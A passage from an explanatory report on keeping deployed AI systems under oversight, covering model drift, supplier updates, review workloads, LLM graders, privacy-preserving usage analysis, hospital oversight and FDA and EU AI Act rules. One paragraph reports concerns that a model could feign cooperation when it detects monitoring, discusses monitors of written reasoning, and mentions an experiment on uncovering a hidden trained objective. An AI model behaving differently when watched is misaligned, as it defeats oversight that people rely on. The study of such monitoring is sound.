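In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin would land on heads 70 per cent of the time if nobody made a prediction. A prediction above 50 per cent adds one-fifth of the excess to that 70 per cent. A model trained on flips made before any predictions predicts 70 per cent, which is 20 points above 50, so the true chance becomes 74 per cent. A model retrained on the new flips predicts 74 per cent, and the true chance moves to 74.8 per cent. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the true chance both settle at 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively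 stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

Retraining provably converges if the error function is suitably well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model does not always have the smallest error. In the coin example, the model with the smallest average squared error would predict about 83 per cent, while the true chance would be about 77 per cent. The prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Similarly, a bank's model could reduce its average error by pushing risky borrowers closer to default, and a monitor that tracked only the size of its errors would record this as an improvement.

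A related feedback loop occurs when developers train a generative model on text or images that include its own earlier output. According to a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Airbnb's assistant could have a mild form of the same problem. If staff routinely accept its drafts, the resulting labels would favour the kind of drafts it already writes, and the next model would learn from those labels.

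The people who use a system may also change. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who came to rely too much on software that marked suspicious areas in breast scans, and who became less likely to detect disease themselves. The software could have performed exactly as it did in testing while diagnoses got worse. To notice this, a hospital would have to measure its radiologists' decisions as well as the software's output.

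### When the system itself changes

A system can also become less accurate because someone has changed its software, even if its users and the correct answers stay the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models, on eight tasks. For one task, they gave the models 500 prime numbers and 500 that were not prime, and asked them to reason step by step about whether each was prime.

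GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in the March version to 51.1 per cent in the June version, barely better than guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to reason, the March version of GPT-4 got 59.6 per cent right and the June version 51.0, a much smaller difference. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come from how the June version responded to that instruction.

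Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, argued that they had confused capability with behaviour. A developer can change how a chatbot responds through cheap additional training, while the abilities it learned in its original, expensive training stay largely the same. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

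Chen and colleagues' later test included composites, and GPT-4 still declined sharply. The two results may differ because the teams chose their numbers differently. The reply used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could probably recognise many of the easy cases and guessed on the others. So although GPT-4 did get worse on the later test, neither test shows that it had lost a general mathematical ability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told *Scientific American* ("Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time") that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

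This distinction would have been little help to a company that had built a product on GPT-4. The reply acknowledges that a change in behaviour can break such a product just as a loss of capability can. OpenAI did offer fixed versions, but at the time it kept each available for only a few months.

The size of such changes varies widely between tasks. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 standard tests at monthly and daily intervals. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, under 5 per cent. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but they show why a deployer should keep its own set of questions and repeat them whenever its supplier changes something.

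A fault in the serving software can have the same effect without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- A routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent.
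- A faulty setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some people who had asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- A change to the code that chooses each token exposed an older bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, the software sometimes discarded the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and they removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause.

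Anthropic first released a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The company had tests, spot checks and small canary groups, but none caught the problem in time. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, which made the tests less sensitive. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

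An average can easily hide a fault of this kind. If a chatbot normally gives a bad answer to 5 per cent of requests, and a fault raises this to 50 per cent for the 0.8 per cent of requests that reach the wrong server, the overall rate rises only to 5.36 per cent. To detect that rise reliably, engineers would need to grade about 59,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If they compared the two kinds of server directly, a dozen or so answers from each would probably be enough. Monitoring should therefore record the hardware, settings and model version that produced each answer.

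The fault also did more harm to some users than its average rate suggests. Once the software sent a request to the wrong server, it was likely to send later messages in the same conversation there too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would continuously run quality tests on the servers that people use. This is sensible, since a test on a correctly configured server would not have revealed the routing error. But such tests did not prevent the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which again involved changes outside the model's weights.

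### How quickly models age

The examples so far show that each cause can do harm, but not how common the harm is. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tried to measure this for conventional predictive models. They tested four common types of model on each of 32 datasets, which covered weather forecasting, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each combination of model type and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random later period.

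They measured ageing by dividing the model's average squared error on the later data by its average squared error at the time of training. A ratio of 1 means the model has not aged, and a ratio of 2 means its error has doubled. They found degradation in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations, although they had chosen data with no abrupt changes and models that performed well at first.

The 91 per cent figure can't be applied to all AI systems in use, because the sample covers only a few kinds of problem. Fifteen of the 32 data sets came from American airports and 11 from individual shares. The figure also counts mild and severe declines together. On some data the error barely changed for several years. On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate while a neural network worked well for about a year and then failed badly. Models of flight delays and waiting times got better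 and worse in a yearly cycle, although the data had no obvious seasons.

Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain ageing and should not be used alone to trigger retraining. The advice on retraining is convincing, since the same drift ruined one model and left another almost untouched. The claim about ageing needs qualifying, because a fixed model's expected error cannot change unless the inputs or the correct answers change in some way. Their models must therefore have met some drift, perhaps too subtle to see in a chart, and the choice of model determined how much damage it did.

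### When periodic checks are enough

All this partly supports the objection to continuous monitoring that most drift is harmless and a stable system needs only an occasional check. Even *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), a study of how to monitor such drift, accepts that drift matters in practice only if it affects performance. A company with a lot of data will also detect changes too small to matter. At 200,000 cases a month, a statistical test would flag a shift from 50/50 to 49.7/50.3 in the assistant's mix of cases, although this would lower its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

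False alarms also increase with the number of inputs a team monitors, as they do with the number of measures in a rollout. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring* recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

Retraining a model after every drift alarm could make it worse. Vela and colleagues warn that retraining can make a model forget what it learned earlier or settle on worse weights, and note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for this reason. It is usually better to respond to an alarm by labeling some recent cases and checking whether accuracy has fallen.

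The objection is therefore right about alarms based only on inputs, and about some systems. For example, a factory might run its own copy of a model to inspect one unchanging product under fixed lighting. The inputs, correct answers and software may then stay the same for years, and checking a monthly sample of labelled cases would probably be enough.

But a company has to establish that a system is stable before relying on infrequent checks. Vela and colleagues chose steady data, and most of their models still got worse over time. A year of good results from the weather-forecasting neural network did not guarantee another. The company should also work out how much harm could accumulate between checks. If the assistant's accuracy fell by 2.5 points and Airbnb checked it every three months, the assistant would send staff up to 15,000 extra wrong drafts before anyone noticed, depending on when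 the fall began.

Checks at fixed intervals are also poorly timed for some causes. A new refund policy, a supplier's update or a merger between two hospitals can make a system worse overnight, and the deployer often knows about the event in advance. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals watch for such events and recheck their models after each one. For example, a routine update to a hospital's record system may change the definition of a variable that a model uses. A deployer that combined periodic samples with a check after every such event could monitor a stable system fairly cheaply. It would still depend on its suppliers to announce their changes, and in August 2025 Anthropic did not realise at first that a routine change to its servers had made its product worse.

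## What continuous oversight requires in practice

To oversee an AI system continuously, an organisation repeats the same round of work for as long as it uses the system. Its staff record what the system did, choose what to measure, judge a sample of cases and compare the results with a threshold. If the results are worse than the threshold, somebody investigates the cause and decides what to do, and the engineers add the failure to the tests for the next version.

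### Records and measures

The engineers who run the system keep the records. For Airbnb's assistant, these would include the version, prompt and search results behind each draft, and a dated log of outside events such as a new refund policy. The records are often stored in different places, since the document search may run on the company's own servers and the language model on a supplier's. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult across a system spread out like this. Engineers can make it easier by giving each request an identifier that every component stores. Otherwise they may know that a draft was wrong and that the search tool failed 40 times that day, but not whether the two were connected.

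A deployer that buys an AI system should keep its own records. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for hospitals that use AI to assess heart disease, allows the vendor to supply documentation and updates but makes the hospital responsible for an independent record of the version in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends also recording the clinician's own interpretation whenever the AI's output materially affects care. The records need only contain enough for someone to reconstruct what happened.

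Few large companies kept such records in 2022. Only 2 per cent reported keeping a log of AI incidents, and 9 per cent reported documenting their data and models, according to research cited in *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024). In the same research, 76 per cent reported ethical commitments, ethics staff or public work on the subject. These figures have probably risen since. A company may also not know which systems to log, because some employees use AI services through personal accounts.

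The people who understand the task should choose the measures, with help from engineers who know what the records contain. Workshop participants mentioned two traps. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are plentiful. The other is Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If Airbnb judged its assistant by how quickly staff closed cases, staff could improve the figure by closing cases before guests were satisfied.

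Hospitals can count overrides, the cases in which a clinician rejects the system's output. A fall in overrides may mean that the outputs have improved or that busy clinicians have stopped checking them. To find out which, the hospital has to assess a random sample of outputs separately.

### The cost of reading flagged conversations

Suppose that people have a million conversations a day with a chatbot and that one in 10,000 is harmful. The developer can't have people read them all, so it uses a classifier, a model that flags suspicious conversations. The classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The number of flags per day is

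$$100\times 0.90+999{,}900\times 0.01\approx 10{,}090$$

Only 90 of these conversations, or about one in 112, are harmful. If a reviewer can judge 200 conversations a day, spending less than two and a half minutes on each, the developer needs about 50 reviewers on duty every day, or about 70 employees working five-day weeks. Each reviewer would see fewer than two harmful conversations a day and could easily stop paying attention.

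False alarms account for almost all of this work. If the developer reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the reviewers would have about 1,090 flags to read, which would take five or six people. If it instead raised the catch rate to 99 per cent, they would find nine more harmful conversations with almost the same workload.

A second stage can also reduce the number of reviewers needed. Suppose a slower, more capable model reads the 10,090 flagged conversations and passes 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones to human reviewers. They then have to read about 580 conversations, of which 81 are harmful. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents has a similar structure.

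The table compares this with other ways of choosing what people read. It assumes that reviewers always judge correctly.

| What people read | Conversations a day | Reviewers on duty | Harmful ones found | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all conversations | 10,090 | 50 | 1 | 99 |
| Everything the classifier flags | 10,090 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| A random tenth of the flags | 1,009 | 5 | 9 | 91 |
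| Flags that a second model passes on | 581 | 3 | 81 | 19 |

Reviewers can follow a trend by reading a tenth of the flags. In 30 days they would find about 270 harmful conversations, enough to estimate the rate of flagged harm to within about 12 per cent of its value. But nobody would help the people in the other 81 flagged conversations each day. This may be acceptable if the harm is a rude answer, but not if users are threatening to kill themselves.

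The figures for two stages are optimistic if both models make similar mistakes. A harmless conversation that the first model wrongly flagged is probably hard for the second model to classify too. If the second model passed on 20 per cent of these false alarms, people would have about 2,080 conversations to read, which is work for ten reviewers. The developer should also have someone check the conversations the second model discards. About one in 1,060 of them would be harmful, so a person who read 200 a day would find one roughly every five days.

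The ten harmful conversations that the classifier never flags are much harder to find, because they are among almost 990,000 others. A person who read 200 of those a day would find one about every 16 months. The developer can instead read conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, where missed cases are more likely, insert test conversations that it knows to be harmful, or follow up user complaints. All of these methods could still miss a kind of harm that nobody had imagined or reported.

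### Outcomes, people and model graders

Once a team has chosen its cases, somebody has to judge whether each result was good, because an unusual case may still have a correct result. The most reliable evidence is an outcome, such as whether a refund matched the policy. When no outcome is available, the team can ask people who know the work. Asking users is cheaper, but participants in NIST's workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

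Many teams use a language model as the grader. It can read far more than people can, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose a grader marks a share $m$ of the assistant's drafts as wrong. If people check a sample and find that it catches a share $s$ of the drafts that really are wrong, and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the good ones, the true share of wrong drafts is

$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

For example, if the grader marks 5 per cent of drafts as wrong, catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the good ones, about 3.4 per cent of drafts are actually wrong. If the supplier then updates the grader and it begins to mark 3 per cent of good drafts as wrong, the share it marks rises to 6 per cent, and the assistant seems to have become worse although it has not changed. The team therefore needs to record the grader's version too, and to compare the grader with human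 reviewers again after each update.

An agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who worry that a model could appear cooperative when it detects monitoring and pursue other goals when it is unlikely to be caught. Reviewers should therefore check the agent's recorded actions. Some developers also use monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although researchers have yet to establish how best to build them. To keep that reasoning informative, a developer might have to deploy a slightly less capable model or pay more to run it, which Baker and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, call a "monitorability tax".

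### From an alarm to a repair

The organisation should set its thresholds before release. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives this job to a hospital oversight body with clinical, technical, safety, privacy and legal members. The body would also approve how often to review the system and how staff should report incidents. Its suggested grounds for action include more false alarms, missed cases that matter clinically, unacceptable differences between groups of patients, and worse calibration. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20 per cent of the patients to whom it assigns a 20 per cent risk turn out to have the disease.)

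A team without a threshold for investigating mistakes tends to argue about each bad week separately. An analyst can calculate how often a proposed threshold would trigger an investigation. Suppose that 1 per cent of the assistant's drafts normally promise the wrong refund and staff check 500 drafts a week, so they expect to find five mistakes. If they investigate whenever they find 11 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every year and a half. If the true rate triples, they will find at least 11 in nearly nine weeks out of ten. If it doubles, they will find that many in only about four weeks out of ten, so they might take two or three weeks to notice.

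Some workshop participants said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. It makes sense for the investigators, usually an engineer and someone who knows the work, to first check whether the measurement has changed, including the grader, the sampling or the definition of a mistake. They can then run the stored inputs through the old and new versions. If both now give wrong answers, the cause is probably outside the update, such as a policy that nobody added to the document library. Retraining the model without this step could leave the fault in place and add new ones.

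A person with the authority to act at any hour decides what to do. That person may restrict the system to certain users or tasks, patch it, roll it back or retire it. Restriction is often the quickest choice when the cause is unclear. Airbnb, for example, could switch off drafts about refunds and leave the rest of the assistant running. A rollback is better if the fault began with an update and the old version still suits current conditions. Retirement makes sense if the faults keep returning or the supplier no longer maintains the model.

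None of these choices works well if people can't do the job without the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that human oversight is meaningful only if clinicians have the time and authority to reject an output and can work safely when the system is unavailable. The NIST guidance that Dotan and colleagues quote also includes recovery, decommissioning, and ways for people to appeal or override a decision in a monitoring plan.

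Finally, the test engineers turn the failure into test cases. They should keep some variants out of the training data, because a model trained on the exact examples may pass the test without learning to avoid the fault. Without these tests, a later change can bring the old fault back, much as Anthropic exposed an older bug in August 2025 when it removed a workaround.

Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute have built a framework called AEGIS for deciding whether a new version of a medical model may go into use. They published it in October 2026, according to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report. AEGIS uses rules set in advance to approve a new version, approve it conditionally, refer it for clinical review, or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, which is useful because rejecting an update does not make the current version safe.

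### How Clio summarises private conversations

A classifier looks for known kinds of harm, but a developer also needs to learn about unexpected uses of its system. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study these without having employees read users' conversations. In the design the company published in 2024, a language model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and the model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and the model checks the remaining summaries for private information. An analyst might learn that several thousand people had asked about disputes with landlords, but not who they were or what they wrote.

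Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers, Tamkin and colleagues, on the trade-off between privacy and detail. Suppose the 100 harmful conversations a day in the earlier example were spread evenly across 20 unrelated subjects. With only five conversations a day on each subject, a minimum group size large enough to protect users could remove them all. A tool like Clio is therefore better at finding common uses than rare abuse.

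It is also hard to be sure that a description contains nothing private. Rao and colleagues cite research in which software designed to detect personal information missed most of the sensitive material in sexually explicit stories that people write with chatbots. A passage can be private without containing a name. The times and details of an agent's actions can also help an outsider identify its user.

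Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what users intend. A parent and someone planning a poisoning might ask the same question about household chemicals, and a summary would put them in the same group. Clio also cannot directly observe the full effects on society. It could show that many people asked for help with job applications, but not whether they got the jobs or who lost out. The patterns it finds among Claude users may also not hold for another company's chatbot.

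Chatterji and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT use, which Rao and colleagues mention, also reported only aggregated results. Other systems are designed for data that stays inside the developer's or deployer's organisation, which allows more detail but requires users to trust the organisation's safeguards. A tool that reports only aggregated results cannot pause an individual session, as OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can.

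### What developers and deployers each know

Developers know how they trained and tested their models, what changed in the latest update and, if their contracts allow it, what many customers ask. Deployers know their own policies and users, and they can see what happened after the system gave its answer. Each needs some of the other's information. A hospital can see that a model misses tumours in scans from a new machine, but only the developer can check whether the training data included such scans.

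Information from the developer can matter a great deal, as an experiment cited by Rao and colleagues shows. Several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A deployer that rents a model usually lacks that access too.

Deployers also benefit when the developer combines their reports. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same model, and each averages one dangerous miss a month. After an update, each sees two. A single hospital would see two or more misses in about a quarter of ordinary months, so it would have little reason to worry. A developer that received all 50 counts would see 100 misses instead of the expected 50, which would almost never happen by chance.

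Combined figures can hide a local fault. Suppose one hospital had ten misses in a month and the other 49 had one each. The hospital with ten would know at once that something was wrong. The developer might well ignore the total of 59, because chance alone would produce a total at least that high in more than one ordinary month in ten.

In a useful exchange of information, the developer would announce each version and explain what changed, and deployers would report failures along with the number of cases in which they could have occurred. Rao and colleagues report several obstacles to this, drawn from their workshops and earlier research. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Activity logs may contain personal data that a deployer cannot legally share without consent. Some customers are unwilling to pay for monitoring features,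 which gives suppliers less reason to build them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility according to what each party can do. Developers define the intended use, document the system's limits and validate updates. Hospitals evaluate the system locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents. Clinicians interpret each output in light of the patient's condition. It would be unfair to hold clinicians responsible for everything, since they can't inspect the training data or change an update, and are unlikely to detect drift by observing only their own patients. Hospitals still depend on developers for information, so they should probably make notice of updates a condition of purchase.

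### How often to check

The right interval between checks depends on how much harm can build up before anyone responds. Suppose a fault adds $r$ to the failure rate of a system that handles $v$ cases a day. If the team checks every $T$ days, waits $L$ days for the correct answers and takes $R$ days to respond, the average number of extra failures is roughly

$$H\approx r\,v\left(\frac{T}{2}+L+R\right)$$

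The first term is $T/2$ because a fault that begins at a random time begins, on average, halfway between two checks. The formula also assumes that the next check detects the fault.

At 200,000 cases a month, a 2.5-percentage-point fall in the accuracy of Airbnb's assistant means about 167 extra wrong drafts a day. If reviewers take two days to judge a sample and engineers take one day to respond, quarterly checks would allow about 8,000 extra wrong drafts, weekly checks about 1,100, and continuous checks about 500. Moving from quarterly to weekly checks achieves most of the reduction, and weekly checks cost less than continuous ones.

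Continuous checks help even less when a bank has to wait a year to learn whether borrowers default. Moving from monthly to daily checks would shorten the total delay from about 381 days to 367. The bank would do better to find an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed payment, which it could check every month.

Continuous monitoring is most useful when signs of harm appear quickly and the team can act quickly. An agent that can delete files or send money also needs checks before it acts, because a check afterwards may be too late. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that administrative tasks may need only an audit afterwards, while diagnoses, treatments and decisions that a system can carry out itself need stronger checks beforehand. People often cannot keep up with a fast system, so having a person approve every step may be impractical. A company can instead require approval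 only for actions that are hard to undo.

Periodic checks are enough for slow changes and moderate harm. Checks triggered by events suit a deployer that controls its own version and hears about changes elsewhere. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new versions, altered data inputs, new devices, changes in the patient population and redesigned workflows as reasons for a hospital to reassess a system. Event-triggered checks are seldom enough alone, because a slow change in who gets sick may never appear in a log. Drift tests can help a deployer decide when an extra check is worthwhile.

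Some suppliers update their models frequently, which leaves little time for checks between updates. For this reason, Holly Wiberg, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended that health systems automate recurring checks, according to TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*. Software can repeat a fixed set of questions every night at little cost, so people can concentrate on the answers that changed.

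### Oversight in hospitals

Responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clear, even in hospitals, which have professional standards, incident reporting and staff who see the results of their decisions. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum". The phrase refers to gaps in how duties are assigned and carried out, not to an absence of applicable law.

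Many proposals make a named clinician or clinical service responsible for each system and have the clinicians who use it check its outputs. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. Patients seem to want this too. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 per cent of patients thought the doctor performing an endoscopy needed to oversee the AI. The doctors were worried about liability, extra work and becoming dependent on the software.

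BMJ Future Health objects that clinicians are already working at the limits of their time and attention. In spring 2020, for example, Epic's sepsis model generated 1,363 alerts a day across 24 hospitals. Spending five minutes on each alert would take about 114 hours a day, or nearly five hours per hospital. A rule that somebody must check every alert therefore provides little protection unless the hospital also gives clinicians time to do it.

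Some evidence suggests that formal oversight often ends when a hospital begins to use a system. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and early testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The researchers published a six-point checklist for managing such systems from design to maintenance.

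This finding is worrying, but Yesil goes too far in concluding that hospitals have no such oversight. His article does not identify the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen. A study may also omit a hospital's oversight arrangements, especially if the researchers finished writing before routine use began. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none with formal oversight would be compatible with up to 22 per cent of such projects reporting it. Informal oversight can also matter, as it did when nurses raised the problem with the sepsis alerts.

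Other evidence suggests that monitoring is underdeveloped, though it too comes mostly from published work rather than surveys of hospitals. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The reviewers found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on measures and statistical methods. Interest was growing, however, and the review included almost four times as many sources from 2023 as from 2019.

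Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, told TechTarget that most organisations have no way to monitor their models continuously. He now runs a health AI company and gave no figures to support the claim.

Hospitals often lack a baseline for the outcomes that matter most to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three had evaluations of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search used one American trial registry and one database of publications, so it may have missed some studies. For most of these devices, though, a hospital would have no earlier trial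 to compare its own patients' outcomes with. To have a baseline, it would need to start recording those outcomes before it switched the system on.

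## How rules treat systems that change after approval

A regulator approves an AI product based on tests of one version. The manufacturer may then want to retrain the model, support a new scanner or fix a fault, and each change creates a version the regulator has not approved. Manufacturers would put off improvements, including repairs, if every change needed fresh approval, but if no change needed it, the approved version would soon no longer be in use.

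The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get certain future changes approved in advance. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on a new assessment whenever a change is substantial.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA first described a "predetermined change control plan" for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022 with section 515C of the device law, which the FDA reproduces in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). Under that section, a manufacturer need not file a supplemental application for a change that follows its approved plan.

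The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
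3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps these parts. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol requires the company to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version catches at least 85 per cent of collapsed lungs on each brand, using images it kept out of training.

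The company retrains the model for a new scanner and tests it on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs. The model catches 360 of them, or 90 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably at least 87 per cent, so the company can release the update without asking the FDA again. If the company had tested only 60 X-rays and the model had caught 54, the rate would also have been 90 per cent, but the true rate would probably have been at least about 82 per cent, which is too low a bound for release. The company would have had to collect more images or keep the old version.

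Now suppose the company wants the same software to read children's X-rays. The plan does not describe this change, so the company needs a new submission even if the model does very well in tests. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also describes when a modification still requires a new submission.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan include only a "limited number" of modifications, described specifically, as FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) reports, so the plan can't cover almost anything. This makes the plan easier to review, but it works best for changes the company can foresee. An unexpected fault may need a repair that the plan doesn't include.

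Advance approval also relies on the manufacturer following its own protocol, since the FDA does not review each update before it reaches patients. FDA Law Blog raised the question of whether the agency would reject a plan from a company that had violated the rules on controlling design changes. Rejection would be reasonable, because a good protocol offers little protection if the company doesn't follow it.

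### Reassessing after a substantial change

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and some AI in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (in most cases, the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does this without an outside body, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The Act's equivalent of approval is therefore often a company's documented judgement of its own product.

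Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of the system after a "substantial modification". Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes this as either a change that may affect whether the system complies, such as a new software architecture, or a change in its intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification under the Act if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

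Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, or retrain it regularly on the past year's applications, which could slightly change how its accuracy differs between demographic groups. It might use the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, without changing the code. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr leaves all four cases open, and when he wrote in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

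Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a model that updates itself better than one that engineers occasionally rebuild.

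This exception resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA reviews a manufacturer's list of changes before the device goes on sale, while a company that makes hiring software assesses itself. The company could therefore describe a wide range of future changes and conclude that they were all acceptable. An authority might disagree later, but by then the company could have released many versions. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment reduces the work of later reassessment.

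The retailer could also become the provider, and take on the provider's duties, if it substantially modified the hiring system. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the Act, the original vendor would then have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the retailer access for testing. This should help the retailer assess the model, which would be hard to do without knowing anything about its training.

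Testing each version of a system on its own can miss risks that arise from how systems interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn of deterioration afterwards. The warning system applies stricter thresholds to patients whom the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer data, as its change plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

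Suppose 50 patients move from the high-risk group to the low-risk one as a result, and ten of them deteriorate. If the warning system catches 90 per cent of deteriorating patients under the strict thresholds and 70 per cent under the loose ones, it now misses three of the ten instead of one. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and the second has not changed its software at all.

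General-purpose chatbots raise a more basic difficulty, because most have no conformity assessment to compare a later version with. If a company gives all its employees a chatbot and HR staff start using it to compare job candidates, it is unclear whether the company has turned it into a high-risk system. If the threshold for this is low, many ordinary employers would become providers. Schnurr adds that an agent might take on high-risk work without anyone having decided to use it for that purpose.

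### Monitoring duties and when they begin

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still complies (*Article 72*, European Commission edition). The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and, where relevant, cover the system's interaction with other AI systems. The vendors in the hospital example would therefore have a reason to look for the extra missed cases.

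The duty also covers drift, which Article 43(4) does not. If the labour market changed and the hiring software began to reject good applicants, the provider would not need a new assessment, because nobody would have altered the product.

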